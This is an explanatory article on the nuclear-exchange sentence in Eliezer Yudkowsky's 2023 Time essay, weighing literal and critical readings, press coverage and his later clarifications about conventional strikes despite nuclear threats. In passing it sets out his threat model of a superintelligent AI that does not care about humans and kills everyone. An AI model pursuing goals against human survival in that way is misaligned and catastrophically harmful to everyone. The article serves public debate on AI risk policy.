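# The nuclear-exchange passage in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 Time essay

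## The essay and what the passage says

On 29 March 2023 Time magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems, because he expected them to kill everyone. Near the end he wrote a 49-word sentence about nuclear war. Some readers took it as a call to use nuclear weapons, or as a statement that nuclear war would be better than advanced AI. Yudkowsky answered within two days that he had meant conventional strikes, carried out even under a nuclear threat, but people still argue about the sentence.

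### The pause letter and the halt

OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest language model, two weeks before the essay. Fortune (2023) reported that, in the company's own tests, GPT-4 scored at the 88th percentile or higher on the American law school and college admission exams and in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth on the bar exam. In an email of 16 March, which Yudkowsky printed in the essay, his partner wrote that she had seen GPT-4 beat those tests on the same day that a child, Nina, lost a tooth.

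At the end of the month the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). (The institute's page dates it 22 March, but Yudkowsky wrote on the 29th that it had come out that day. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had shared the embargoed text too early.) The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories delayed. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and ordinary AI research could continue.

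Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. Time described him as a decision theorist who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and who had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence. Aligning such an AI, which would have broadly human-level abilities or better, means getting it to pursue what its makers want. He wrote that he respected the people who had signed and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he thought they were "asking for too little to solve" the problem.

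Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, he says, and a system that doesn't care could find other uses for their atoms. He thinks making it safe could easily take thirty years, a figure he got by halving the sixty-odd years AI research had taken to get to where it was in 2023. If the first attempt failed, nobody would be left to try again. He says many researchers privately expect a catastrophe, but that researchers keep going because each believes the others will go ahead anyway. He concludes that people outside the industry have to stop the work.

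The day after the essay appeared, a reporter read the line about everyone dying to the White House press secretary and asked whether it was crazy. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she laughed at the reporter's delivery and said the administration had "a comprehensive process in place".

Instead of a six-month pause, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. They would track every specialised chip sold. Militaries would get no exception. He considered an exception for AIs trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters at all. If the United States moved first, it would have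 to convince China that it wasn't seeking an advantage.

A halt of this kind has an obvious weak point, which is the country that stays out. The passage is about that country.

### Training runs, clusters and the vocabulary of nuclear war

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips work through an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many simple calculations at once, and a GPU cluster is a site where thousands of them work together on one job. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 GPUs for 90 to 100 days, according to an analysis of leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The scale matters for the passage because a spy agency has some hope of finding 25,000 chips that run in one place for three months, and an aircraft can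 hit them.

Yudkowsky gave no number for "large". The Future of Life Institute suggested that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold of total computation, since most researchers regard that total as a good proxy for how powerful a system is. Any such threshold would soon be out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the largest AI data center in the world is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia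 has 7% of its capacity.

A *nuclear exchange* is a war in which at least two sides fire nuclear weapons at each other. Yudkowsky refers once to a "full" exchange, presumably one in which the sides fire most of their nuclear weapons. *First use* means being the first side in a conflict to fire a nuclear weapon.

*Deterrence* means preventing an act by credibly threatening a response to it. A government that deters does not want to carry out its threat, and never has to if the threat works. In a dispute over a datacenter, both sides can use deterrence. An alliance may threaten to bomb the site to stop anyone from building it, and the builder may threaten nuclear retaliation to prevent the bombing. Each side then has to guess how serious the other is.

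### The wording

The text itself is not in doubt. jacquesthibs (2023), in a forum post under the essay's own title, copied the passage on the day Time published it, and the sentences about airstrikes and nuclear exchange match later copies word for word. (One nearby sentence differs trivially: the early copy has "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries", and later ones drop "anyone".)

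Yudkowsky first writes that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A rogue datacenter is a computing site built in defiance of the halt. The target is therefore a country that never promised to observe the halt. David Mathers, commenting under the forum post the next day, objected that attacking such a country "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, replied that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then flagrantly ignored it could also expect a response, perhaps a military one, from the convention's members.

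Daniel_Eth also pointed out that Yudkowsky was asking governments to adopt a policy for certain circumstances, not to bomb anything right away. Daniel_Eth thought that if the major powers had already agreed on a halt, diplomacy and sanctions would come before airstrikes, and smaller countries might simply give in. That is plausible, but Yudkowsky didn't write it. He didn't list any steps between the intelligence report and the strike, name the country that would fly the mission, or set a standard of proof for the intelligence. In *bruce's Shortform*, a forum user writing as bruce wondered which superpower Yudkowsky would trust to identify such a site correctly. Yudkowsky was a little clearer about the weapon, since "airstrike" ordinarily means bombs or missiles with conventional warheads, although aircraft can carry nuclear ones too. He did not mention, at this point, whether the country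 under attack has nuclear weapons of its own.

In the next two sentences, Yudkowsky tells governments not to frame any of this as a conflict of national interests. The sentence about nuclear exchange follows and has two parts.

In the first half, Yudkowsky advises governments to tell other countries openly that stopping AI from wiping out humanity "is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Because he uses the passive ("is considered"), he doesn't quite say who considers it a priority, though the governments in the agreement are the natural candidates. He also doesn't explain "priority", which could refer to very different policies. A government could spend more on one goal, choose it whenever the two conflict, or refuse to trade away any of it for any amount of the other.

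In the second half, he says diplomats should also make clear that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if nothing less will lower "the risk of large AI training runs". He drops the word "full" here, so the exchange could be of any size. He does not name the allies. In a note on Twitter on 31 March, he imagined Britain, the United States and China on one side and Russia on the other, a grouping most people would not call "allied". "Some risk" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in three. "The risk of large AI training runs" could mean either the chance that somebody carries out such a run or the danger that follows if somebody does.

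He did not write, in either half, who would fire the first nuclear weapon. He also never wrote that an ally would fire one.

### Ranking, accepting a risk, using a weapon

Yudkowsky ranks preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also says that allied nuclear countries should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large AI training runs, and that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. These are separate points, and a reader who combines them will see a more alarming proposal than any of them is alone.

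The ranking itself is hard to dispute. Extinction kills everybody, and a nuclear exchange, however terrible, would probably leave survivors. bruce called the claim close to trivially true, but added that the comparison works just as well the other way round: stopping a *nuclear war* that would wipe out humanity matters more than stopping AI training runs. Each version gives priority to whichever danger it pairs with extinction. The actual disagreement is about how likely a training run is to end in extinction, and a ranking of outcomes can't settle that.

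Accepting a risk is a separate matter, as some simple arithmetic shows. Let *E* stand for how bad extinction would be and *N* for how bad a full nuclear exchange would be. The ranking amounts to *E* > *N*. Now suppose that a policy of airstrikes lowers the chance of extinction by *p* and raises the chance of a nuclear exchange by *q*. Someone who only weighs expected losses will favour the policy when

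*p* × *E* > *q* × *N*.

If extinction is ten times as bad as a nuclear exchange, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth up to ten points of extra nuclear risk. But if the policy doesn't lower the chance of extinction at all, say because the builder hides the chips underground, it is worth no nuclear risk, however much worse extinction may be. So a person can rank extinction as worse than a nuclear exchange and still reject the policy. A person who thought the two equally bad would still accept one point of nuclear risk to remove five points of extinction risk. Yudkowsky asked governments to declare both the ranking and a willingness to run some nuclear risk, but he gave no numbers for either.

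Neither inequality is about firing a nuclear weapon. Firing one would be an action, and people have reasons to refuse an action besides how bad its outcome would be. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, listed some of these reasons three days after the essay appeared, in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023). Someone may believe that outcome X is worse than a war and still refuse to start the war, for instance because they follow a rule against starting wars, because endorsing one war makes others more likely, or because people gave them the power to start it only on the understanding that they wouldn't.

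Ngo's larger point was that audiences differ in how they interpret such claims. Among philosophers, he wrote, a person can claim that a child's accidental death is worse than the murder of an old person, other things being equal, and nobody will take it as a defence of murdering old people. He called this a decoupling norm, under which listeners consider the claim by itself. Policy debate mostly follows what he called contextualizing norms, under which listeners expect a speaker to deal with the implications of a claim, and will often take "X is worse than Y" as support for bringing about Y to avoid X. The ranking in the nuclear sentence has this form, and Yudkowsky made it in a magazine for general readers, in the middle of a list of things that governments should do. That setting doesn't change the ranking, but it makes it easy to understand why some readers would take it as a recommendation.

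### "Nuclear war is preferable to a training run"

The best-known summary of the passage is some version of the claim in Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Does that claim match the passage's wording?

In the ranking, Yudkowsky weighs a full nuclear exchange against "AI extinction scenarios". He mentions training runs only in the second half, which is about risk, and there he weighs them against *some risk* of an exchange. The summary takes nuclear war from the ranking and the training run from the second half, and compares the two, which Yudkowsky did not do. It also omits the words "risk of", which he used twice in the second half.

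A defender of the summary might argue that because Yudkowsky thinks powerful AI kills everyone, he sees a completed training run as an extinction scenario, so the two comparisons are the same. This is partly right. Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody builds a "too-powerful AI" under present conditions, he expects every human being to die shortly afterwards. The argument holds for an AI of that kind, and the ranking commits him, or at least the governments he is advising, to treating it as worse than a full nuclear exchange.

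In the essay, "too-powerful AI" and "large training run" mean different things. GPT-4 came out of a large training run and did not kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that the thresholds that matter may not be obvious, that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. If so, a given run may well be harmless, but nobody can tell beforehand which one won't be. That is a reason to fear every large run as a gamble, and it fits the second half of the passage, where he weighed one risk against another. It doesn't mean that he would prefer certain nuclear war to a single completed run.

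The summary's second fault is the word "preferable", which describes a choice between two outcomes when one of them is bound to happen. A person who drives a sick child to hospital over icy roads accepts some risk of a crash, but doesn't find crashes preferable to fevers. The driver hopes for neither and has made a judgment about probabilities, which may be a bad one. Critics could reasonably argue that Yudkowsky's judgment was bad because he greatly underestimated the risk of a nuclear exchange and overestimated the danger from AI, and that argument would address what he wrote.

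### What the allies might be willing to do

If the summary is not an accurate paraphrase, we still have to work out what Yudkowsky was telling the allied countries to be ready for. Several readings fit at least some of his words, but they disagree on the two most important points, which are what kind of weapon would be used and who would fire first.

| What the allies would be ready to do | Weapon used on the datacenter | Who would fire a nuclear weapon first |
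|---|---|---|
| Attack a non-signatory with nuclear weapons | Nuclear | The allies |
| Threaten a nuclear attack to make a country stop training | None if the threat works, nuclear if it fails | The allies |
| Fight a war over the datacenter, knowing that it could turn nuclear | Conventional | Either side |
| Bomb the datacenter even though its owner threatens nuclear retaliation | Conventional | The datacenter's owner |
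| Tolerate some added chance of an exchange, from whatever policy slows training | Unstated | Unstated |

A reader who sees nuclear attack in the passage can point to the phrase "allied nuclear countries", since there seems little reason to mention that the allies have nuclear weapons if they won't use them. A reader who disagrees can answer that an exchange takes two armed parties, so a sentence about the risk of one has to mention nuclear countries. "Run some risk" also fits the nuclear-attack reading poorly, because people run risks of things they hope to avoid, and a government that plans to launch its missiles isn't running a risk of launching them. The phrase doesn't quite rule the reading out, though, since a country that fires first does run the risk that the other side fires back and the attack becomes an exchange.

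Whether a reader arrives at a nuclear or a conventional reading depends a lot on whether they still have the airstrike in mind after the two sentences that follow it. If they do, the nuclear sentence seems to address an obvious worry, that the rogue datacenter might belong to a country with nuclear weapons, by telling the allies not to let a nuclear threat deter them. If they don't, they have to think of an action themselves, because the sentence doesn't name one. Yudkowsky never connected the two explicitly in the passage with a phrase like "even if that country has nuclear weapons".

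On 30 March, a day before Yudkowsky explained what he had meant, Mathers described the proposal as advance commitment to pre-emptive military strikes, "including against nuclear powers". He was appalled by it, and added in a footnote: "At least I assume that's what he means". So a careful and hostile reader could reach the conventional reading without Yudkowsky's help, though Mathers was unsure he had it right.

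Some commenters on Ngo's post argued over how much guessing is legitimate. One held that a reader should fit the sentence into an existing picture of how deterrence and red lines work, and that people without such a picture had substituted a simpler and crazier sentence. A second replied that "run some risk" was needlessly vague and could mean many different things. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky's sentence doesn't mention deterrence or red lines, so a reader who finds them there is filling in context, just like a reader who finds a nuclear first strike. On this view, the words alone support only the last row of the table, a risk of unstated size from an unstated cause. That seems right about the nuclear sentence in isolation, but it is less convincing about the passage, because Yudkowsky himself supplied the airstrike as context one paragraph earlier.

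## The case that the passage endorses nuclear war

Some critics thought the passage endorsed nuclear war without thinking that Yudkowsky wanted anyone to launch a missile. Their better argument was that an airstrike on a datacenter in a nuclear-armed country would lead to nuclear war, whether or not the first bomb was nuclear. They said Yudkowsky plainly knew this, because he mentioned nuclear war three sentences later.

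### The first objections

The essay drew anger on Twitter within hours. In the forum thread where jacquesthibs had posted extracts from the essay, the commenter lilly wrote early on 30 March that the reaction on Twitter "seems okay so far". Half an hour later jacquesthibs replied with links to 19 critical tweets from 16 accounts, including those of the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, the technologist Perry Metzger and Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI. The reply contains only links, so it doesn't show what the tweets objected to.

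Achiam was afraid that somebody would attack people in his field, and his objection, at least, did not depend on the essay's mention of a nuclear exchange. In tweets of 29 March, reprinted in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he predicted that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point" and called the demand for airstrikes on rogue datacenters "a direct call for violence".

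In the forum thread, a commenter called titotal complained that Yudkowsky advocated "risking nuclear war for the sake of preventing mere" training runs. Later that day titotal (2023), in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, called the nuclear sentence vaguer than the rest and took it to mean a threat to bomb datacenters in nuclear-armed countries. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) Brinkmanship means pushing a dispute towards war and gambling that the other side will give way first, so someone who wanted war would have no need of it.

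Another commenter, justsaying, wrote more angrily that the United States should not be willing to bomb Chinese datacenters and risk a global nuclear war, and that doing so would be "suicidal and we all know it". The commenter granted that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%, as justsaying did.

Neither of these two accused Yudkowsky of wanting nuclear weapons fired. They accused him of being far too ready to risk it.

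### How Vice got from a risk to a war

Vice went further. Its headline misstates the comparison Yudkowsky made, and the article itself makes bolder claims. In the first sentence, the writer reports that Yudkowsky wants governments to hold off artificial general intelligence with "the threat of nuclear war". In the next paragraph, the writer adds that he "said" the world must be willing to bomb GPU clusters and to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology".

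Vice attributes both airstrikes and a threat to nuke to Yudkowsky, but only the airstrikes are in his essay. The closest the essay comes to such a threat is its advice that diplomats make explicit the allies' willingness to run some risk of a nuclear exchange. Vice has a case, because when a nuclear-armed government tells a rival through official channels that it is prepared to risk a nuclear exchange, the rival will probably take this as a nuclear threat. But Yudkowsky's words fit the conventional reading just as well, while Vice's paraphrase does not. The paraphrase also widens the target from countries that build large clusters to countries that do research.

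To its credit, Vice prints both disputed sentences in full, so a reader can check the paraphrase against them. (The writer is less careful elsewhere. Yudkowsky's ceiling on computing power becomes a ceiling on "power draw", and the phrase "anything but a conflict of national interests" stands in quotation marks although he never wrote it.)

The writer then says that the relevant countries are the United States and China, and that if either bombed a datacenter in the other, it "would start a war, full stop". As evidence, the writer cites the Chinese balloon that the American military shot down that February, arguing that if the United States won't put up with a balloon, it would surely answer an airstrike on San Antonio with the full force of its military. That seems a fair guess about an airstrike, but the balloon is an odd example, since the two countries did not go to war over it.

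A larger gap is that Vice argues that an airstrike leads to war but gives no separate reason why the war would turn nuclear. Instead, it reports that Yudkowsky "made clear that nuclear threats are on the table" and that the great powers "should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange". The most important step therefore rests on a doubtful reading of his sentence. Yudkowsky put preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear exchange. A government could agree with him and still stop well short of an exchange, either because something milder had worked or because an exchange wouldn't help.

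The last step in the argument is that a full exchange between the United States and China would kill billions and starve billions more, so Yudkowsky is "willing to kill potentially billions of people". This treats the risk of nuclear war as a certainty and counts the deaths as killings by Yudkowsky, even though whoever retaliated would cause many of them.

Vice's low opinion of AI probably made these steps easier. Vice describes the AI systems of 2023 as "stochastic parrots", Timnit Gebru's term for programs that string likely words together without understanding them, and contrasts a danger that may never arrive with nuclear weapons, which "exist right now". In the earlier inequality, *p* × *E* > *q* × *N*, this amounts to setting *p* at about zero. Then even a small nuclear risk isn't worth running, and a reader who sets *p* that low has little reason to care whether Yudkowsky was asking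 for a small risk or a large one.

### The same essay without the nuclear sentence

Other outlets emphasized different parts of the essay. Futurism reported that Yudkowsky wanted "to militantly put an end to" AI and quoted the sentence about destroying a rogue datacenter, but did not mention nuclear weapons. It still used harsh language, saying that Yudkowsky wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary" and that violators would have "hell to pay", neither of which he wrote. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, opened its report with the cap on computing power, the tracking of chip sales and the readiness to blow up rogue datacenters.

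lilly ran a small test of her own kind of reader, by sending the essay to four friends who didn't work on AI. Two of them found it overwrought, one found it hard to argue with, and all four leaned towards more caution with AI. In lilly's summary of what they said, which the friends saw before it went up, nobody brings up nuclear war or even the airstrikes. Four people whom lilly picked are not much of a sample. Still, together with the two news reports, they suggest that the nuclear reading did not force itself on everyone who opened the magazine.

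Still, the omission matters, because someone who knew the essay only from Futurism wouldn't learn that Yudkowsky had told governments to accept some risk of nuclear war, which is surely the part of his proposal that most needs defending. Vice did report that part, but it also attributed to him a good deal he hadn't said.

In early April, Mike Solana, who runs the newsletter Pirate Wires, wrote in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* that the essay treated "an accelerated risk of nuclear war" as preferable to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot. He was ruder than Vice but more exact in one respect, because he kept the word "risk", which Vice's headline left out. He got the other side of the comparison wrong, since OpenAI had already released GPT-4 and Yudkowsky was trying to stop the training of its successors.

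Solana then listed what he took to be Yudkowsky's demands, including bombing any country that tried to build new GPU clusters, "including any nuclear power". Solana added the phrase about nuclear powers himself. The addition is reasonable because it states outright what the nuclear sentence seems to imply, and it is consistent with Yudkowsky's own explanation. Solana wrote that "something like this" would obviously risk nuclear war.

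### From an airstrike to an endorsement

At full strength, and without Vice's claim about threats to nuke anyone, the argument looks like this:

1. A country that builds a rogue datacenter will probably have nuclear weapons.
2. If another country bombs it, it will retaliate, and the war will become nuclear.
3. Yudkowsky knew this when he proposed the bombing.
4. Whoever knowingly proposes the first step endorses the last.

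It would follow that he endorsed nuclear war, even if every bomb he asked for was a conventional one.

A participant in Community Notes, Twitter's system for users to propose corrections to posts, made much the same case on 2 April in a note kept by Birdwatch Archive (2023). The writer conceded that the essay said "airstrike" rather than "nuke", but argued that most countries capable of that much computing have nuclear weapons, so an attack on one "is likely to provoke a nuclear war".

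Yudkowsky never said that the non-signatory would have nuclear weapons. The essay's sentence about a "rogue data centre" begins with "a country outside the agreement", so Greg Colbourn can't be right that the phrase means a reckless group acting without a government, perhaps a terrorist cell, as he suggested in jacquesthibs's thread. Another commenter, Jason, added that bombing such a group would mean bombing some country's territory anyway, unless the group worked from a ship in international waters. Jason also asked why Yudkowsky would bring up nuclear weapons if he had only terrorists in mind.

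Jason's question is a good one, and it shows that the passage at least allows for a nuclear-armed target, though not that such a target is likely. Yudkowsky wanted both the United States and China inside the agreement, so Vice's example of one bombing the other would arise only if one of them refused to join. Then again, the non-nuclear countries that could build a big cluster include Japan, Germany and South Korea, all American allies that Washington would press hard to sign. A country rich enough to build a cluster and independent enough to defy everyone else might well have nuclear weapons, or a protector that did. It's therefore sensible to assume that the target would probably have one or the other, but the critics have to supply that premise themselves.

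The essay's wording counts against the critics on how the target of a strike would respond. Yudkowsky wrote of "some risk" of a nuclear exchange, which implies that he expected most such confrontations to end in some other way. He may have been wrong, but the essay can't settle whether a strike on a nuclear power would escalate, because that depends on governments and armies. The critics did not agree on this either. Vice wrote that war was certain, the Community Notes writer thought nuclear war likely, and Solana said only that there was an obvious risk.

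justsaying tried to pin the matter down by asking Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, for two percentages. One was the chance of a large nuclear war if the United States bombed a Chinese datacenter, and the other was the share of the danger from AI that the strategy would remove. These are more or less the *q* and *p* of the inequality. Bensinger had just written that a 15% risk of extinction from AI would be reason to fear it far more than nuclear war, but that compares two dangers and says nothing about how much a bombing would change either. justsaying got no reply.

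The passage helps the critics most by showing that Yudkowsky knew his proposal risked nuclear exchange. Many people who propose a risky policy leave out the worst possible outcome, and can say afterwards that it hadn't occurred to them. Yudkowsky can't say this, because he named the risk himself.

But Yudkowsky showed only that he knew there was a risk. The argument works only if he knew that nuclear war was certain or nearly certain to follow. If Vice is right that a strike means certain war, the natural conclusion is that he badly misjudged the danger and so did not knowingly choose that war. The critics' claim that he was wrong about escalation therefore weakens their claim that he endorsed the result.

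They can still argue that he would have accepted the war even if he had been sure it would follow. Suppose again that extinction is ten times as bad as a full exchange, and that a strike makes an exchange certain. Someone who only weighs expected losses would still order the strike if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than ten percentage points. Yudkowsky thought extinction was the most likely result of continuing to develop AI, so he might well believe a strike would lower the risk that much. This argument is better than the one about airstrikes, but it depends on his beliefs about AI and assumes he would decide by weighing expected losses. In the passage itself, he didn't propose accepting a certain nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of extinction.

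This argument assumes that proposing the first step endorses the last. Nothing in the essay supports that premise, and most people don't apply it consistently. Devin Kalish, commenting in the forum thread a week after publication, gave the example of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which commits members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Losing a single member to an invasion would surely be less bad than a global nuclear war. NATO's governments accept some chance of that war by promising to defend every member, but nobody concludes that a supporter of Article 5 endorses nuclear war.

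Kalish, who was fairly comfortable with Yudkowsky's proposal, also saw a weakness in the comparison. Some international commitments risk nuclear war, and others allow countries to punish a state that develops forbidden weapons, but there isn't really an existing arrangement that does both. There is another difference. Article 5 applies when an enemy has attacked. In Yudkowsky's proposal the allies drop the first bomb, on a country that has attacked nobody and broken no promise. (He would answer that the datacenter is itself a threat to everyone's life, which is the very thing his critics don't believe.)

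People usually hold whoever starts a war more responsible for how it ends, and they're right to. If the critics are also right about how a nuclear power would respond, that is enough to call the proposal reckless, which is close to what justsaying and titotal called it. But it doesn't show that Yudkowsky endorsed nuclear war, because being reckless means taking an unjustified risk of something you aren't trying to bring about.

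## Yudkowsky's answer: conventional strikes despite a nuclear threat

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter. On 30 March he rejected the charge that calling for a treaty is calling for violence, and on 31 March he explained what he meant by the sentence about nuclear exchange. He has kept to that interpretation since, though his examples have changed.

### The March 31 addendum

Yudkowsky began the second note, the March 31 addendum, by complaining that if you tell people to see something in a text that isn't there, they will see it, even when the intended meaning would be obvious to a fresh reader.

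He then said he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign an agreement against large training runs. He proposed that if a non-signatory is building a datacenter that might kill everyone on Earth, other countries should be willing to destroy the datacenter pre-emptively, even if the non-signatory has nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate with them.

He then clarified the disputed wording. He wrote that being willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange, adding in brackets "initiated by the other country", is different from being willing to use nuclear weapons. Finally, he defended the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons, which he said "continues to make sense to me", and saw no need to abandon it when adding "first use of GPU farms" to the list of forbidden things.

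There is decent evidence that he meant this all along, rather than thinking up a milder version under pressure. This reading fits both the phrase "run some risk" and the airstrike a paragraph earlier. Mathers, who disliked the proposal, had guessed it the day before.

Yudkowsky was less convincing when he said that any plain reading would give this result unless somebody had lied to the reader first, since Mathers hadn't been sure of his guess. Yudkowsky also argued that if he had wanted nuclear first use he would have said so "in words, very clearly", because nobody should be vague about that. This is a good reason to doubt the nuclear-attack reading. But nobody should be vague about bombing a nuclear power in defiance of its threats either, and he hadn't said that explicitly in Time.

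The addendum also leaves a gap, because Yudkowsky didn't say whether the allies should fire back if the non-signatory launches nuclear weapons first. A taboo on first use doesn't forbid it, and in a nuclear exchange both sides launch. So even on his account, the allies might bomb a country's datacenter, come under nuclear attack in response, and then fire nuclear weapons at that country.

### Russia, and why he wanted the threat made in advance

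Yudkowsky illustrated the sentence with a case. Suppose Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs carry some risk of annihilating their own populations and everybody else. Russia then sets out to build a large GPU farm. The three would not think it in their interest to let Russia go ahead, he wrote, even if it were "a true and certain fact" that Russia would answer the farm's destruction with nuclear weapons. (He calls the three "the Allies", so by "allied nuclear countries" he apparently meant countries that have joined together over AI, whatever else divides them.)

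The addendum goes well beyond the Time essay, in which he asked governments to run *some risk* of an exchange. He now describes an alliance that strikes even though it knows for certain that nuclear retaliation will follow. He is making a claim about what three governments would decide in a hypothetical case, but he gives no hint that he thinks they would be wrong. Critics who suspected that he would accept a nuclear war to stop a dangerous datacenter have better support in the addendum than in the essay.

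The case for a strike also requires more than the "some risk" of annihilation that Yudkowsky wrote into it. In the earlier arithmetic, a strike that made an exchange certain had to lower the chance of extinction by more than ten percentage points to be justified. On those numbers, a government that put the danger at 5% should not strike the GPU farm. The case does work on Yudkowsky's own, higher estimate.

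But he used the example mainly to argue about what the allies should say beforehand. Suppose the allies have already decided to strike, and Russia doesn't know it. Russia's leaders may reason that no government would sacrifice its cities to destroy a datacenter, so a firm promise to retaliate with nuclear weapons will make the allies back down. They make the promise and build the datacenter, and the allies bomb it anyway. Russia must now either start a nuclear war it never expected to fight or admit it was bluffing. If its leaders had known that the allies would not back down, they might never have built it.

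For this reason Yudkowsky wanted the allies to make clear, well in advance, what they believed and how they would act. He added that this would hold even if the GPU farm were harmless, because Russia needs to predict the allies' behaviour, which depends on what they believe. Even someone who thinks the fear of AI is nonsense can accept this point, since if a group of nuclear powers is going to bomb something, everyone is safer knowing what it is.

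But the argument assumes that the alliance has already decided to strike. If it hasn't, publicly promising to bomb a nuclear power's datacenter makes it harder to back down, and the alliance may go through with a strike it would otherwise have avoided. The announcement then makes war less likely if Russia believes it and more likely if Russia doesn't. Russia may well not believe it, because leaders who doubt that anyone would accept a nuclear attack over a datacenter have the same reason to doubt an alliance that claims it would.

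To support this argument, Yudkowsky claimed in the addendum that both world wars started because it was unclear what would provoke military force, but he gave no details. He was more careful in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which left out the First World War. There he described as "one historical view" the idea that Germany invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Hitler had misread a British warning. On this view, Hitler read the messages himself instead of having diplomats explain them, and he mistook their polite phrasing for a willingness to give way. Yudkowsky added that Saddam Hussein is thought to have made a similar mistake before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

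The Polish case only partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Britain did warn Hitler in 1939, but Yudkowsky's point is that the warning was too polite and blunter words would have helped. If Hitler simply doubted that Britain would fight, blunter words from the same government might have changed little.

### What he conceded, and who got to read it

In a further note, Yudkowsky granted some of what critics such as Mathers had said about non-signatory countries. He did not dispute that most international agreements bind only their signatories. He also agreed that it is "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a non-signatory, though he thought Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor was a precedent.

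He also said that he didn't expect governments to adopt the plan and instead expected "that we all die". He did not withdraw the proposal, though, and thought a coalition of nuclear countries could still carry it out if a lot of people decided one day that they didn't want to die. He called this last resort horrible and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to make sure there would be other options.

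In the same note he explained, better than he had in Time, why he needed the nuclear sentence. In his view, getting every country on Earth to sign voluntarily would be impossible, but a halt imposed by a coalition on the others would be extraordinary but possible. The coalition would have to be willing to bomb a holdout's GPU farm even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. Otherwise any country with nuclear weapons could veto the halt by threatening to use them. His example of a holdout was again Russia.

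These explanations reached fewer people than the essay did, and not always together. Yudkowsky wrote them on Twitter, and readers pasted them into discussions on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about his ideas for years. Time's page was behind a paywall in some countries and crowded with advertisements, so he wanted a copy on the blog of his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He also agreed to let LessWrong's administrators post one. Their copy included some of his clarifying notes from Twitter, but a commenter complained that it lacked "the final addendum". That was probably the note with the concessions, which came after the other two. If so, people who read the essay there learned that he hadn't proposed nuclear strikes, but not that he considered his actual proposal extraordinary and unlikely to happen.

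### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky repeated the proposal in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, the two want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of 2024's best chips, under treaties backed by the threat of bombing datacenters. They hold that countries must be prepared to bomb an unregistered site even if this risks nuclear war, "because datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". The book explicitly links the airstrike to the risk of nuclear war, which the Time essay did not.

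The reviewer in The Spectator's *The end is nigh* was not won over, writing that the plan had "a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war, saving AI the job". The reviewer also doubted, with some sarcasm, that China would sit still while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. "AI research" is too broad, since the plan is about large clusters and dangerous research. Otherwise, the reviewer is objecting to something Yudkowsky does propose, and doesn't pretend that he asked for nuclear strikes.

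MIRI's technical governance team also drafted a treaty, which was posted on the book's website. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of both houses of Congress had asked MIRI what laws would help. It warns that MIRI's staff are not policy experts and may have made "foolish mistakes", and it does not predict that anyone will pass such a treaty soon. One annotation in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* faintly resembles the Time essay, saying that a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". This is milder than the essay, in which Yudkowsky put preventing extinction *above* preventing a nuclear exchange. The annotation compares the two dangers without mentioning who might have to risk one to avoid the other.

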